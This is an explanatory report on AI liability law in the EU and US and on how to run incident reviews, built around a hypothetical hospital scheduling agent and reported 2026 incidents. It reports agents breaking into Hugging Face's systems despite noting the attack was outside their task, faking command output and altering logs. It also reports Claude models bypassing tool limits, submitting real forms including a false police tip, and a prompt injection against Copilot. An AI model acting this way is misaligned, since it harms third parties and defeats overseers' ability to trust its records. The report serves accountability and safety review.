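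The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026; a correction published in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. The old directive still governs earlier products, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers standalone software. The new directive expressly includes software in its definition of a product, and according to DataGuidance's *EU*, one of its recitals treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer.

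Suppose a hospital in Dublin buys the scheduling agent in January 2027. The agent is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers the agent's instructions, its reasonably foreseeable uses, the needs of the people it is meant for, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The existence of a better product doesn't by itself make the agent defective, so the patient can't win just by showing that a rival agent misses fewer faxes.

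The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive gives him several kinds of help:

- If his claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer doesn't, the court presumes a defect.
- The court also presumes a defect if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Cancelling an appointment with the letter unopened may well count as an obvious malfunction.
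- Once he has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, he has to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely.

The developer can rebut each of these presumptions. The directive doesn't define "likely". If the word means more than a 50% chance, the last presumption helps claimants little in countries where they already win on that standard, and much more in countries that demand stronger proof.

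A developer facing a claim for an unavoidable failure would probably rely on the defence that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect. The standard is objective, so the developer must show more than that its own tests found nothing. The developer whose agent cancelled appointments when it couldn't read the fax might escape a negligence claim because its testing was careful, but it would struggle with this defence because anyone could have tried the agent on blurred pages.

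Software developers also lose a defence that other manufacturers keep. A kettle maker can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but a developer can't if the defect comes from software within its control or from its failure to supply a safety update. A developer has this control if it can still send updates.

Software developers can still use the defence about scientific knowledge, but it takes account of what became discoverable while they still controlled the software. Suppose a hidden flaw harms one patient in March 2027, researchers first find a way to detect it in June, and it harms another patient in September. If the developer was still in control in September, then on the most natural reading it can use the defence against the first patient's claim but not the second's.

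If the hospital was also careless, the patient can still recover full compensation from the developer, which may then seek a contribution from the hospital under national law. The hospital counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the agent outside the developer's control, for example by connecting it to a system that lets it cancel appointments when it was built only to suggest them. Switching on a setting that the developer supplied for this purpose probably isn't a substantial modification, since the developer presumably considered the risk.

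The directive leaves out many losses that AI systems cause. Only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. Jake Moffatt would get nothing for a wrongly priced flight because he lost only money, and Hugging Face would get nothing for a break-in because it is a company.

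Member states must write these rules into national law by 9 December 2026. A reviewer should check that the country concerned has done so, because a directive alone doesn't let a patient sue a private company. National laws may also differ on the defence about scientific knowledge, because a state can keep an existing rule that denies it, or deny it for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies this.

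### The American dispute

In the United States, as Lawfare explains, AI developers already owe reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably endanger. If they are careless, they may have to pay for physical harm and property damage. The dispute in 2026 was whether this is enough.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues for strict liability. American courts impose it for "ultrahazardous" activities such as blasting with dynamite, where a serious risk remains however careful everyone is. Porcaro argues that advanced AI puts computer systems at similar risk, since nobody expects its safeguards to be perfect. Under strict liability, judges and juries would no longer have to work out from the latest research what reasonable care requires.

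Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares developing the most powerful AI models to using dynamite and keeping pet tigers. He notes that the law applies strict liability to dangerous activities only when they are also uncommon. Using AI is now common, but few companies train the most powerful models, so the argument for strict liability is stronger against developers than against users.

The Hugging Face breach is a weak example for justifying strict liability, although Porcaro calls it a perfect one. OpenAI had removed safeguards and restarted its tests after seeing agents break out, so the breach looks more like carelessness than a risk that remains despite all reasonable care. Negligence law may be able to deal with it. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally applied strict liability to physical harm and would have to stretch it to cover stolen data.

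In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. He expects negligence to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Another law professor, Anat Lior, points out that negligence can be easier to prove than it sounds. For example, if a driverless car runs a red light, a court may infer fault without examining the car's software.

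Ramakrishnan would extend that kind of inference. He would let a claim reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model does something that closely resembles an intentional wrong or a crime, or clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safety. He would also let people claim for financial or emotional harm when a model's behaviour resembles serious human wrongdoing. Under his proposal, Hugging Face could take OpenAI before a jury by proving what the agents did. OpenAI could still win by showing that it had been careful, so the victim would bear a loss that care could not have prevented.

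The Trump administration prefers existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks support using it to hold developers financially responsible (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Bessent has also said that the government won't shield AI companies from liability (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). If Calo is right about the courts, this policy mostly means relying on negligence. Eastland adds that few precedents address how careful developers must be, or who pays when both the developer and the user shaped what an agent did. Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

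Some senators want to go further. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, Republican Josh Hawley summed up his position as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, urged senators to consider strict liability when agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes bipartisan support for civil and criminal liability for users as well as makers.

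OpenAI's position on liability appears to have shifted. In April 2026, it and Anthropic backed opposing Illinois bills on liability for AI catastrophes (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). The bill OpenAI supported would have limited developers' liability, judging by the title of Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to a Politico report relayed by Stanciuc (2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Stanciuc's account doesn't establish whether those companies would have to pay even if they were not at fault.

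The most detailed of the proposals is a model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). It would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage, or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill covers general-purpose models that are trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and are capable of causing such harm. Developers could not argue in their defense that the model acted on its own, and could not use contracts to make their customers pay. Businesses that deploy the models would not be strictly liable under the bill, but could still be liable for negligence.

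| Proposal | Harm it covers | Would it make OpenAI pay for the Hugging Face breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrahazardous doctrine in its traditional form | Injury and property damage | Probably not |
| Ohm's suggestion to the Senate | Death, injury, damage to critical infrastructure | Probably not |
| Future of Life Institute's bill | Catastrophic harm | Almost certainly not |
| Hawley's principle | Any damage | Yes |

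Most of these proposals are therefore designed for a worse incident than the one that built support for them. That can be sensible, because negligence may be enough for the smaller incident, but a threshold for strict liability creates other problems. With a threshold of 100 deaths, families would have to prove carelessness or a defect after 99 deaths but not after 100.

The institute would also add up harm over any twelve-month period, so many small failures could together count as a catastrophe. Suppose the scheduling agent runs on a frontier model, and forty hospitals together miss 240 urgent faxes a month, or 2,880 a year. If one miss in 25 leads to a death, about 115 people die in a year. The model's developer might then be strictly liable for all of those deaths, even if it had never heard of the scheduling agent and the hospitals had ignored a warning.

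### The European dispute

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. The directive would have kept liability based on fault but made claims easier to prove, by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that a proven fault had caused what the system did.

On 22 October 2026, the parties that support the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, split over whether to revive the withdrawn proposal. Stanciuc reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that manufacturers have to pay for the damage. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook.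 *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had taken a similar view of the risks from autonomous agents at a summit in Dublin that month.

The Product Liability Directive will treat AI software on the market much like a charger, so the charger comparison doesn't show that Europe needs another law. Van Sparrentak has a better argument when she demands rules that also cover testing and development. The directive doesn't help a business whose servers an agent breaks into during a test, and it is unlikely to cover a model that its developer has never released. The AI Act doesn't fill this gap either, because the fines that regulators can impose on developers under it don't compensate victims.

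### Objections to strict liability

Kahn worries that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The last of these could happen because a developer that has to pay for a customer's mistakes may prefer to do the customer's work itself. The Future of Life Institute's bill would strengthen this incentive by preventing developers from passing the cost on by contract.

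A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't monitor or recall the copies. If it must pay for any harm others cause with them, it may stop publishing. Responsibility is also hard to allocate. Axios asks who should pay when a business builds an agent on an open model and runs it in another company's cloud, and the agent harms a third company.

Legislators have answered this objection in different ways. The EU's Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The institute's bill would hold a frontier developer liable for five years after it publishes a model's weights, but only for catastrophic harm that was reasonably foreseeable. The second approach seems better for the most powerful models, because a complete exemption would reward developers for giving up control of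 them. But it would also lead to arguments over what was foreseeable, which are among those strict liability was supposed to avoid.

Limited assets are a harder problem, because a firm can't pay more than it has. Take the earlier deployment that earns 50, and suppose its expected harm of 60 is a 1% chance of causing 6,000 in harm if the firm is careful. Without care, the chance is 1 in 60. The firm has only 1,000. Under strict liability, it expects to pay 10 if it is careful and about 17 if it isn't. Care costs 10 but saves only about 7, so the firm deploys without care. Under negligence, care removes all liability and saves the full 17 or so, so the firm takes care. Strict liability can therefore produce worse behaviour than negligence when the harm from a catastrophe would far exceed the firm's assets.

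Compulsory insurance for the full 6,000 would solve this if an insurer could observe the firm's precautions and charge 60 or 100 accordingly, because the firm would again find the deployment unprofitable. However, insurers have little experience on which to base such premiums, and several developers might suffer the same kind of failure at once. Dattani's *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026) proposes a mutual insurer of frontier AI companies that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. Its members would have a reason to watch each other, since each would help pay for the others' accidents. The mutual could still run out of money, since five companies each paying $200 million a year would need twenty years to cover a single loss of $20 billion.

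The remaining objection is that society would lose the benefits of AI. Altman has said that the world must accept some "bad things" from AI for the sake of its benefits, though not catastrophic risks (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). Weil responds by concentrating on harm to outsiders. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, he is less concerned with changing how companies serve customers with products such as AI doctors. This distinction is reasonable because customers, unlike outsiders, can choose whether a service's benefits justify its risks. But the cancer patient is not clearly a customer or an outsider, because he receives the hospital's services but never chose the agent. Product liability therefore probably protects him better than Weil's rule would.

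Ramakrishnan argues that under every form of liability, fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which society depends on them to do. Strict liability only partly solves this problem. A developer would owe compensation whether or not it knew of the risk, but its internal research may still help a claimant prove what caused the harm. Ramakrishnan concludes that governments also need to regulate frontier AI before harm occurs, with independent experts checking how developers investigate risks.

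### What criminal law can reach

Criminal law is a poor fit for autonomous systems because most serious offences require a guilty state of mind, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness (consciously taking an unjustified risk). The agents that broke into Hugging Face wrote down that the attack was outside their task and carried on. If a human hacker had written this, it would be strong evidence of guilt. But an AI system isn't a legal person, and its reasoning doesn't automatically count as its developer's.

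Courts usually convict a company through the people who work for it. Slabe (2026) explains in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that American law attributes to a company what employees do within their jobs and for its benefit. English law generally does so only for senior managers acting within their authority. If nobody in the company intended the break-in or knew about it, there is no guilty person whose crime either approach can attribute to the company.

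Prosecutors can still charge several kinds of people under existing law. A user who orders an agent to empty bank accounts is guilty of much the same crime as one who does it by hand. A manager who discovers that an agent is causing damage and leaves it running may be criminally liable for the same reason as James Miller, who woke to find his mattress smouldering and went to sleep in another room. In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, the economist Baker (2026) argues that American states could also prosecute AI companies and their heads for criminal negligence. He imagines an AI system that hacks a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes. Prosecutors would have to show more serious carelessness than a civil claimant would, and trace it to the people or company they charged.

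A few offences don't require a guilty mind. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld convictions of senior officers for violations by their employees. An officer could be convicted without knowing of the violation, unless he showed that he had been powerless to prevent it. Those offences concerned food and drugs, and courts have largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties.

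One possible reform is to treat an AI system like an employee. Diamantis argues that if a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the system's conduct should count as the company's own. Slabe objects that the company's guilt would then not depend on how good its safeguards were. A guilty state of mind could also be hard to prove, because a court would have to infer it from patterns of harmful behaviour.

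Slabe prefers a new corporate offence, modelled on a British law against failing to prevent fraud. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it, even if only for internal use. The company would be convicted unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. In a case like the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI would have to justify restarting the tests on 7 July. The offence wouldn't cover a hospital that bought its agent, because the hospital hadn't developed the system.

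Putting the burden of proof on the company is defensible, since it holds the records and can't go to prison. Slabe accepts that strict liability may be right for compensation, but not for crime, because convicting a company that did everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction expresses. Hart's argument against punishing people for what they could not help supports the same conclusion. If the skipped letter was unavoidable, the developer might owe the patient £300,000 under product liability and still have committed no crime.

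## Running an incident review

When a hospital's scheduling agent cancels urgent appointments, the hospital needs its staff to describe what went wrong, including their own mistakes. But staff who expect to be punished for speaking up have good reason to keep quiet. Civil aviation deals with this conflict by keeping the reports used for learning separate from decisions about punishment.

### Learning and blame in aviation

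The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires pilots, maintenance engineers, air traffic staff and others to report events that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety. Their reports' sole purpose is to prevent accidents. Airlines and authorities may not use the reports to assign blame, and employers may not penalise staff for what they reveal.

In a thesis on air safety management, Pont warns that blaming people for honest mistakes may stop them reporting at all. Suppose the hospital's clerks report 20 near misses in a month, and one near miss in ten involves a creased fax. The hospital then has an 88% chance of receiving at least one report about a creased fax. If it disciplines the clerks involved and they report only four near misses the next month, the chance falls to 34%.

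The regulation defines just culture as one that does not punish people for acts, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but does not tolerate "gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts". Staff lose their protection for wilful misconduct, or for a severe disregard of an obvious risk that amounts to a profound professional failure and causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. Ordinary carelessness is much less serious than that. By this standard, a clerk's slip could oblige the hospital to compensate a patient without giving it grounds to discipline the clerk.

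A European declaration on just culture, available from the EU's railway agency (ERA, 2022), adds that organisations should look at the system and contributing factors before individual responsibility. When they judge individuals, they should ignore the outcome. For example, a clerk who approves a cancellation without reading it has done the same thing whether the patient has cancer or a sprained wrist.

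### The substitution test

The psychologist James Reason had already drawn a similar line in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). His decision tree takes a reviewer through roughly these questions:

1. Did the person intend the harm? If so, it was sabotage.
2. Had drink, drugs or illness impaired the person, and was there a good reason for it?
3. Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure? If the procedure was available, clear and workable, this may be recklessness. If it was unworkable, the organisation shares the responsibility.
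4. Would a similarly qualified peer have done the same in the same circumstances? If not, the reviewer asks whether poor training, poor selection or inexperience explains the error before calling it negligent.
5. Does the person have a history of such errors? If so, more training may help, even if this error was blameless.

The fourth question is the substitution test. Suppose a clerk approved a cancellation without opening the letter, although the hospital's rules required her to open every one. If she had 90 seconds for a check that takes four minutes, the rule was unworkable, and reviewers will already have traced the failure to her managers when they answered the third question.

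If the clerk had enough time to read the cancellation, the hospital could give the same queue to ten other clerks without telling them about the incident. If seven of them also approve the cancellation unread, she did what most of her colleagues do. If only one does, the reviewer should look at her training. Asking colleagues what they would have done is easier but less reliable, because they know how the case ended and may overstate how careful they would have been.

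The test is weak when everyone has the same bad habit. If all ten clerks skip the letter, the first clerk passes, but patients are still at risk. The reviewer should then ask why managers tolerated the habit, as the court in *The T. J. Hooper* asked why tug owners did without radios.

### Substituting another model

A reviewer can run the substitution test more easily on software than on people, by giving another model the same prompt, tools and letter, but the result is harder to interpret. If five models each miss the urgency mark 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it only about once in 3,000 attempts. If all five derive from the same base model, they might miss it together nearly 20% of the time. Five matching failures may therefore come from one shared flaw rather than from a task no model could have done. The reviewer should include models from different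 developers and record what is known about their common origins.

A clerk has an excuse if her peers would have made the same mistake. Finding that other models make the same mistake instead gives the hospital evidence that buying a rival product would not have helped. The hospital still has to justify giving the task to any model unchecked.

A model doesn't need protection from punishment as a clerk does, because it has no job to lose, and the hospital can withdraw it the same day. But training can distort the evidence a model produces, much as fear distorts what staff report. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised models for writing about cheating in their reasoning, and the models learned to hide the behaviour. A developer that wants honest records of a model's reasoning should be wary of training the model to make them look better.

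People who report on the model need protection, including the engineer who finds an embarrassing transcript and the clerk who admits she stopped checking. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, bars developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Most incidents are far less serious than a catastrophe, so a company that wants to hear about them has to extend the protection itself.

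### The procedure

Reviewers can organise the work in six steps:

1. Preserve the logs, the model version and the surrounding software before anyone repairs anything.
2. Build a dated timeline of what happened and what each party knew.
3. Split the timeline into decisions, and name the person, team or system that made each one.
4. Find the causes of each decision, using replays where possible.
5. Judge each decision by what its maker could have done and should have known at the time.
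6. Assign repairs and consequences separately.

The first step is urgent because a well-meant repair can destroy evidence. If the hospital updates the agent on the day it discovers the mistake, it may never be able to test the old version. Reviewers should also keep a copy of the logs that the agent can't change. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, reports at least 96 transcripts, more than 7% of the total, in which agents deliberately faked a command's output. The fakes the investigators saw were crude trials. Agents also altered some activity logs, though the investigators did not see them change the source of the transcripts. Reviewers can guard against falsified records by comparing the agent's records with those of the servers it contacted.

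The last step needs separate lists of repairs and blameworthy decisions, because the most useful repair often has nothing to do with the most blameworthy decision. In the hospital's case, the unreadable scan calls for better scanning but no penalty. Filing the developer's March letter calls for a new way of handling warnings, and perhaps consequences for the managers who ignored it. If the same people compile both lists, staff will reasonably suspect that anything they offer for the list of repairs will end up in the list of blameworthy decisions. Larger organisations should use separate teams. The learning team should go first and pass on only the logs and documents.

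### Which records a reviewer needs

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into system factors, which come from how the agent was built; contextual factors, which come from the task and its surroundings; and cognitive errors, which come from how the agent handled the task. They divide cognitive errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. These terms describe visible behaviour, whether or not the agent has a mind.

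| Possible cause | Example at the hospital | Record that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Software shrinks every scan before the model receives it | Change log and the output of each software component |
| Context | The document server returned an error | Tool errors, permissions and state |
| Observation | The agent received a clear letter but overlooked the mark | The scan as received, and the model's written reasoning |
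| Understanding | It read "urgent" but treated the referral as routine | Written reasoning |
| Decision | It recognised the urgency but cancelled to fill the clinic | Written reasoning, standing instructions and training records |
| Action | It chose another patient to cancel but entered this man's number | The planned action beside the command it sent |

Without the internal records, these causes can look identical. Researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's request, or had recognised them and obeyed anyway. The first would be a failure of understanding and the second a failure of decision-making, and a repair for one might not fix the other.

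Written reasoning is the most informative of these records, but it doesn't always match the process that produced the action, so reviewers should check it with replays.

Because complete logs can contain private information, Ezell and colleagues suggest including a redacted version in the incident report and keeping the rest for investigators who request it. They also suggest keeping logs longer for tasks where mistakes are more likely or more serious, which would include cancelling hospital appointments. Some customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing. A hospital may have good privacy reasons for such an agreement, but then only the hospital could have a copy of the evidence. For a serious incident, investigators may also need supervised access to the model.

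### Who must report, and how soon

In aviation, a person who must report an event has 72 hours after becoming aware of it, and the organisation then has 72 hours to tell the authority. If the organisation identifies a safety risk, its preliminary analysis is due within 30 days of the first report and its final analysis, in principle, within three months.

The main AI laws vary more, both in their deadlines and in the harm they cover.

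| Law | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or breaches of fundamental rights | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
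| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents involving large developers' frontier models | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |

The RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, so a reviewer should check which of them apply on the date of the incident. Under the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must tell the developer immediately. Whether an outpatient booking agent counts as high-risk is arguable, because the AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers emergency triage but doesn't mention routine bookings.

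SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers death or injury resulting from loss of control over a model or from tampering with or theft of its weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer to escape controls. If an agent misread a fax and delayed a cancer diagnosis, the incident would probably not qualify.

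These deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time to report. An agent could cause harm in January, the developer could notice in June, and a report two weeks later would still be on time. A regulator that checks only whether reports meet the deadline would miss the main problem, so it should also ask how long each incident went undetected.

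The White House has made a broader demand. According to Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, a presidential task force created on 4 October told AI companies to disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately and called this "not optional". Cross doesn't identify a law that makes the demand binding.

### Anthropic's October 2026 disclosure

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had run commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data without the required token or fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

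According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), one of the forms Claude Haiku 4.5 filled out was on the Philadelphia police's website for unsolved murders, where it indicated that it might have information about a case. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, but a review needs to consider the detection, the reporting and the tip itself separately.

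| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip |
| July | Anthropic starts reviewing records of cybersecurity tests |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds the tip |
| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report |

The discovery date comes from Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026), which dates Anthropic's notice to the police to 8 October. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) and Fortune both give 7 October. If the earlier date is right, Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to tell the police.

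Anthropic had told a Claude model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. In its tip, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of the killer.

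A human tester with the same instructions would almost certainly have known not to send the police invented evidence, so the model does badly on a substitution test against a person. Even if Anthropic meant "destructive" to cover such things, it was relying on the model to interpret a vague word correctly on every page. It had also foreseen that the agent might affect real websites, which is why it wrote the bans. If the test covered 20,000 pages, and one in 2,000 had a form through which a false statement could mislead the police or another public body, Anthropic should have expected the agent to reach ten such forms. Whatever replays might show about the model, Anthropic could easily have prevented the tip by blocking submissions or using saved copies of the pages.

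Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. That explanation doesn't fit the tip well, since there was no restriction to work around. It better fits a case in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping beforehand. Cross identifies these as 20 incomplete visa applications, sent in May and August after practice environments failed to load. If Cross is right, promptly detecting the May submissions would have warned Anthropic about live forms two months before the tip.

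*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Anthropic widened its search for incidents. Anthropic began with cybersecurity tests in which the internet should have been off, then moved to tests where access was permitted. There it looked first for incidents as severe as the break-ins it had already reported, and then for less serious cases. Searching for the worst incidents first was sensible, but it meant that nobody was looking for a false tip.

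Anthropic had also built a real-time detector, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, for models that aggressively probe or escape a test environment, or unexpectedly get online. Submitting a form in a test with permitted internet access involves none of these, so a list of every form submitted would have been more useful. If the agent submitted 400 forms across those 20,000 pages, one person spending 30 seconds on each could have read them all in under three and a half hours. Most of the 72 days were therefore avoidable, though seeing the need for such a list took more foresight than banning the forms.

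After Anthropic found the tip, it needed time to confirm what had happened and find the right contact, but taking nine days to give notice is hard to justify. Anthropic had no obvious way of knowing that the website had marked the tip as spam, so for all it knew, detectives were following a false lead. It could have sent a two-line warning the next day and the details later. Aviation's 72-hour limit would have required notice by 1 October, though the actual date, 7 October, was well within a 15-day limit like California's. A reviewer should ask whether Anthropic held the notice back for the public report, which came out two days later.

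The nine-day delay was the shortest part of the failure and the easiest to avoid. It did no harm, but that was because of the police department's spam filter, not because of anything Anthropic did.

Anthropic quickly switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works, and it is changing how it trains its models. It says its new tools blocked every case in the report, which is encouraging but limited evidence, because it already knew about those cases. Whoever wrote the instructions left a gap that a competent colleague might also have left, so a just culture would protect that person from punishment, though the company would still be accountable for having no second check.

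### How reviews go wrong

**The party under review controls the evidence.** Anthropic investigated itself, and Rijo notes that its report omits the number of incidents and the number of transcripts the company reviewed. Ten incidents in 10,000 transcripts would suggest a very different problem from ten in 100 million, and outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth.

Even an honest company can miss evidence in its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The prospect of an outside review by METR then improved the evidence before the review began. While collecting files for METR in August, staff found transcripts the scan had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched 481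 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

**The scope is too narrow.** METR and Redwood Research showed several signs of independence when they investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI. They took no payment, spoke to staff, and received about 1,300 transcripts with the models' unedited reasoning. But they had only six days at OpenAI, and their agreement with the company limited them to studying how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. OpenAI also defined the relevant period as 7 to 13 July.

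The agreement for METR and Redwood's investigation excluded the decisions for which OpenAI is most open to criticism. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and were still attacking OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the quality of its internal investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI's own report drew partly on METR and Redwood's work, but they did not see the report before publication or check its claims. Their investigation is good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't corroborate OpenAI's account of what its staff knew in May and June.

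Six days may have been reasonable for a first look at a recent incident, and Greenblatt states the limits openly. A fuller review needs more time and broader access. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR has eight weeks, with an option to extend, and access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Before relying on any outside review, a regulator should read its terms and list the decisions the reviewers could not examine.

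A reviewer should not accept "the model did it" as the final cause, but should keep asking why until each cause is something that somebody can change, such as a reward in training, a permission or an instruction. Aviation investigators learned that "pilot error" explains little until they ask why the error was easy to make, and the same is true of "persistence" in an AI system.

Anthropic's four break-ins show why an incident review should examine both the model and its surroundings. The same outside partner had built all four tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. A review that blamed only the model would leave that misconfiguration in place. But the misconfiguration was not solely to blame, because when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude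 Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway.

Sometimes no single change causes a failure. When an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI concluded that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have produced the problem in combination. A review of that incident would need to examine the company's decisions about how to test the changes together, which no individual engineer's work would reveal.

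Fear of lawsuits discourages companies from publishing detailed findings. OpenAI published the dates of the warnings in May and June, and anyone suing it can use those dates. Its lawyers and its competitors' lawyers may advise saying less next time. Complete secrecy would encourage candour inside the company, but it would leave injured people unable to prove their claims.

Aviation offers a compromise. In US civil suits for damages, claimants can't use the conclusions of the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, but they can use its investigators' factual reports. Under European rules, safety and judicial authorities must agree in advance on how to balance justice against the need for safety information. AI reviews could follow the same division, protecting mainly employees rather than the company. At the hospital, the patient's lawyer would get the logs, the timeline and the March letter.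 The clerk's account of how she coped with 400 cancellations a day would go to the people redesigning her job and stay out of her disciplinary file.
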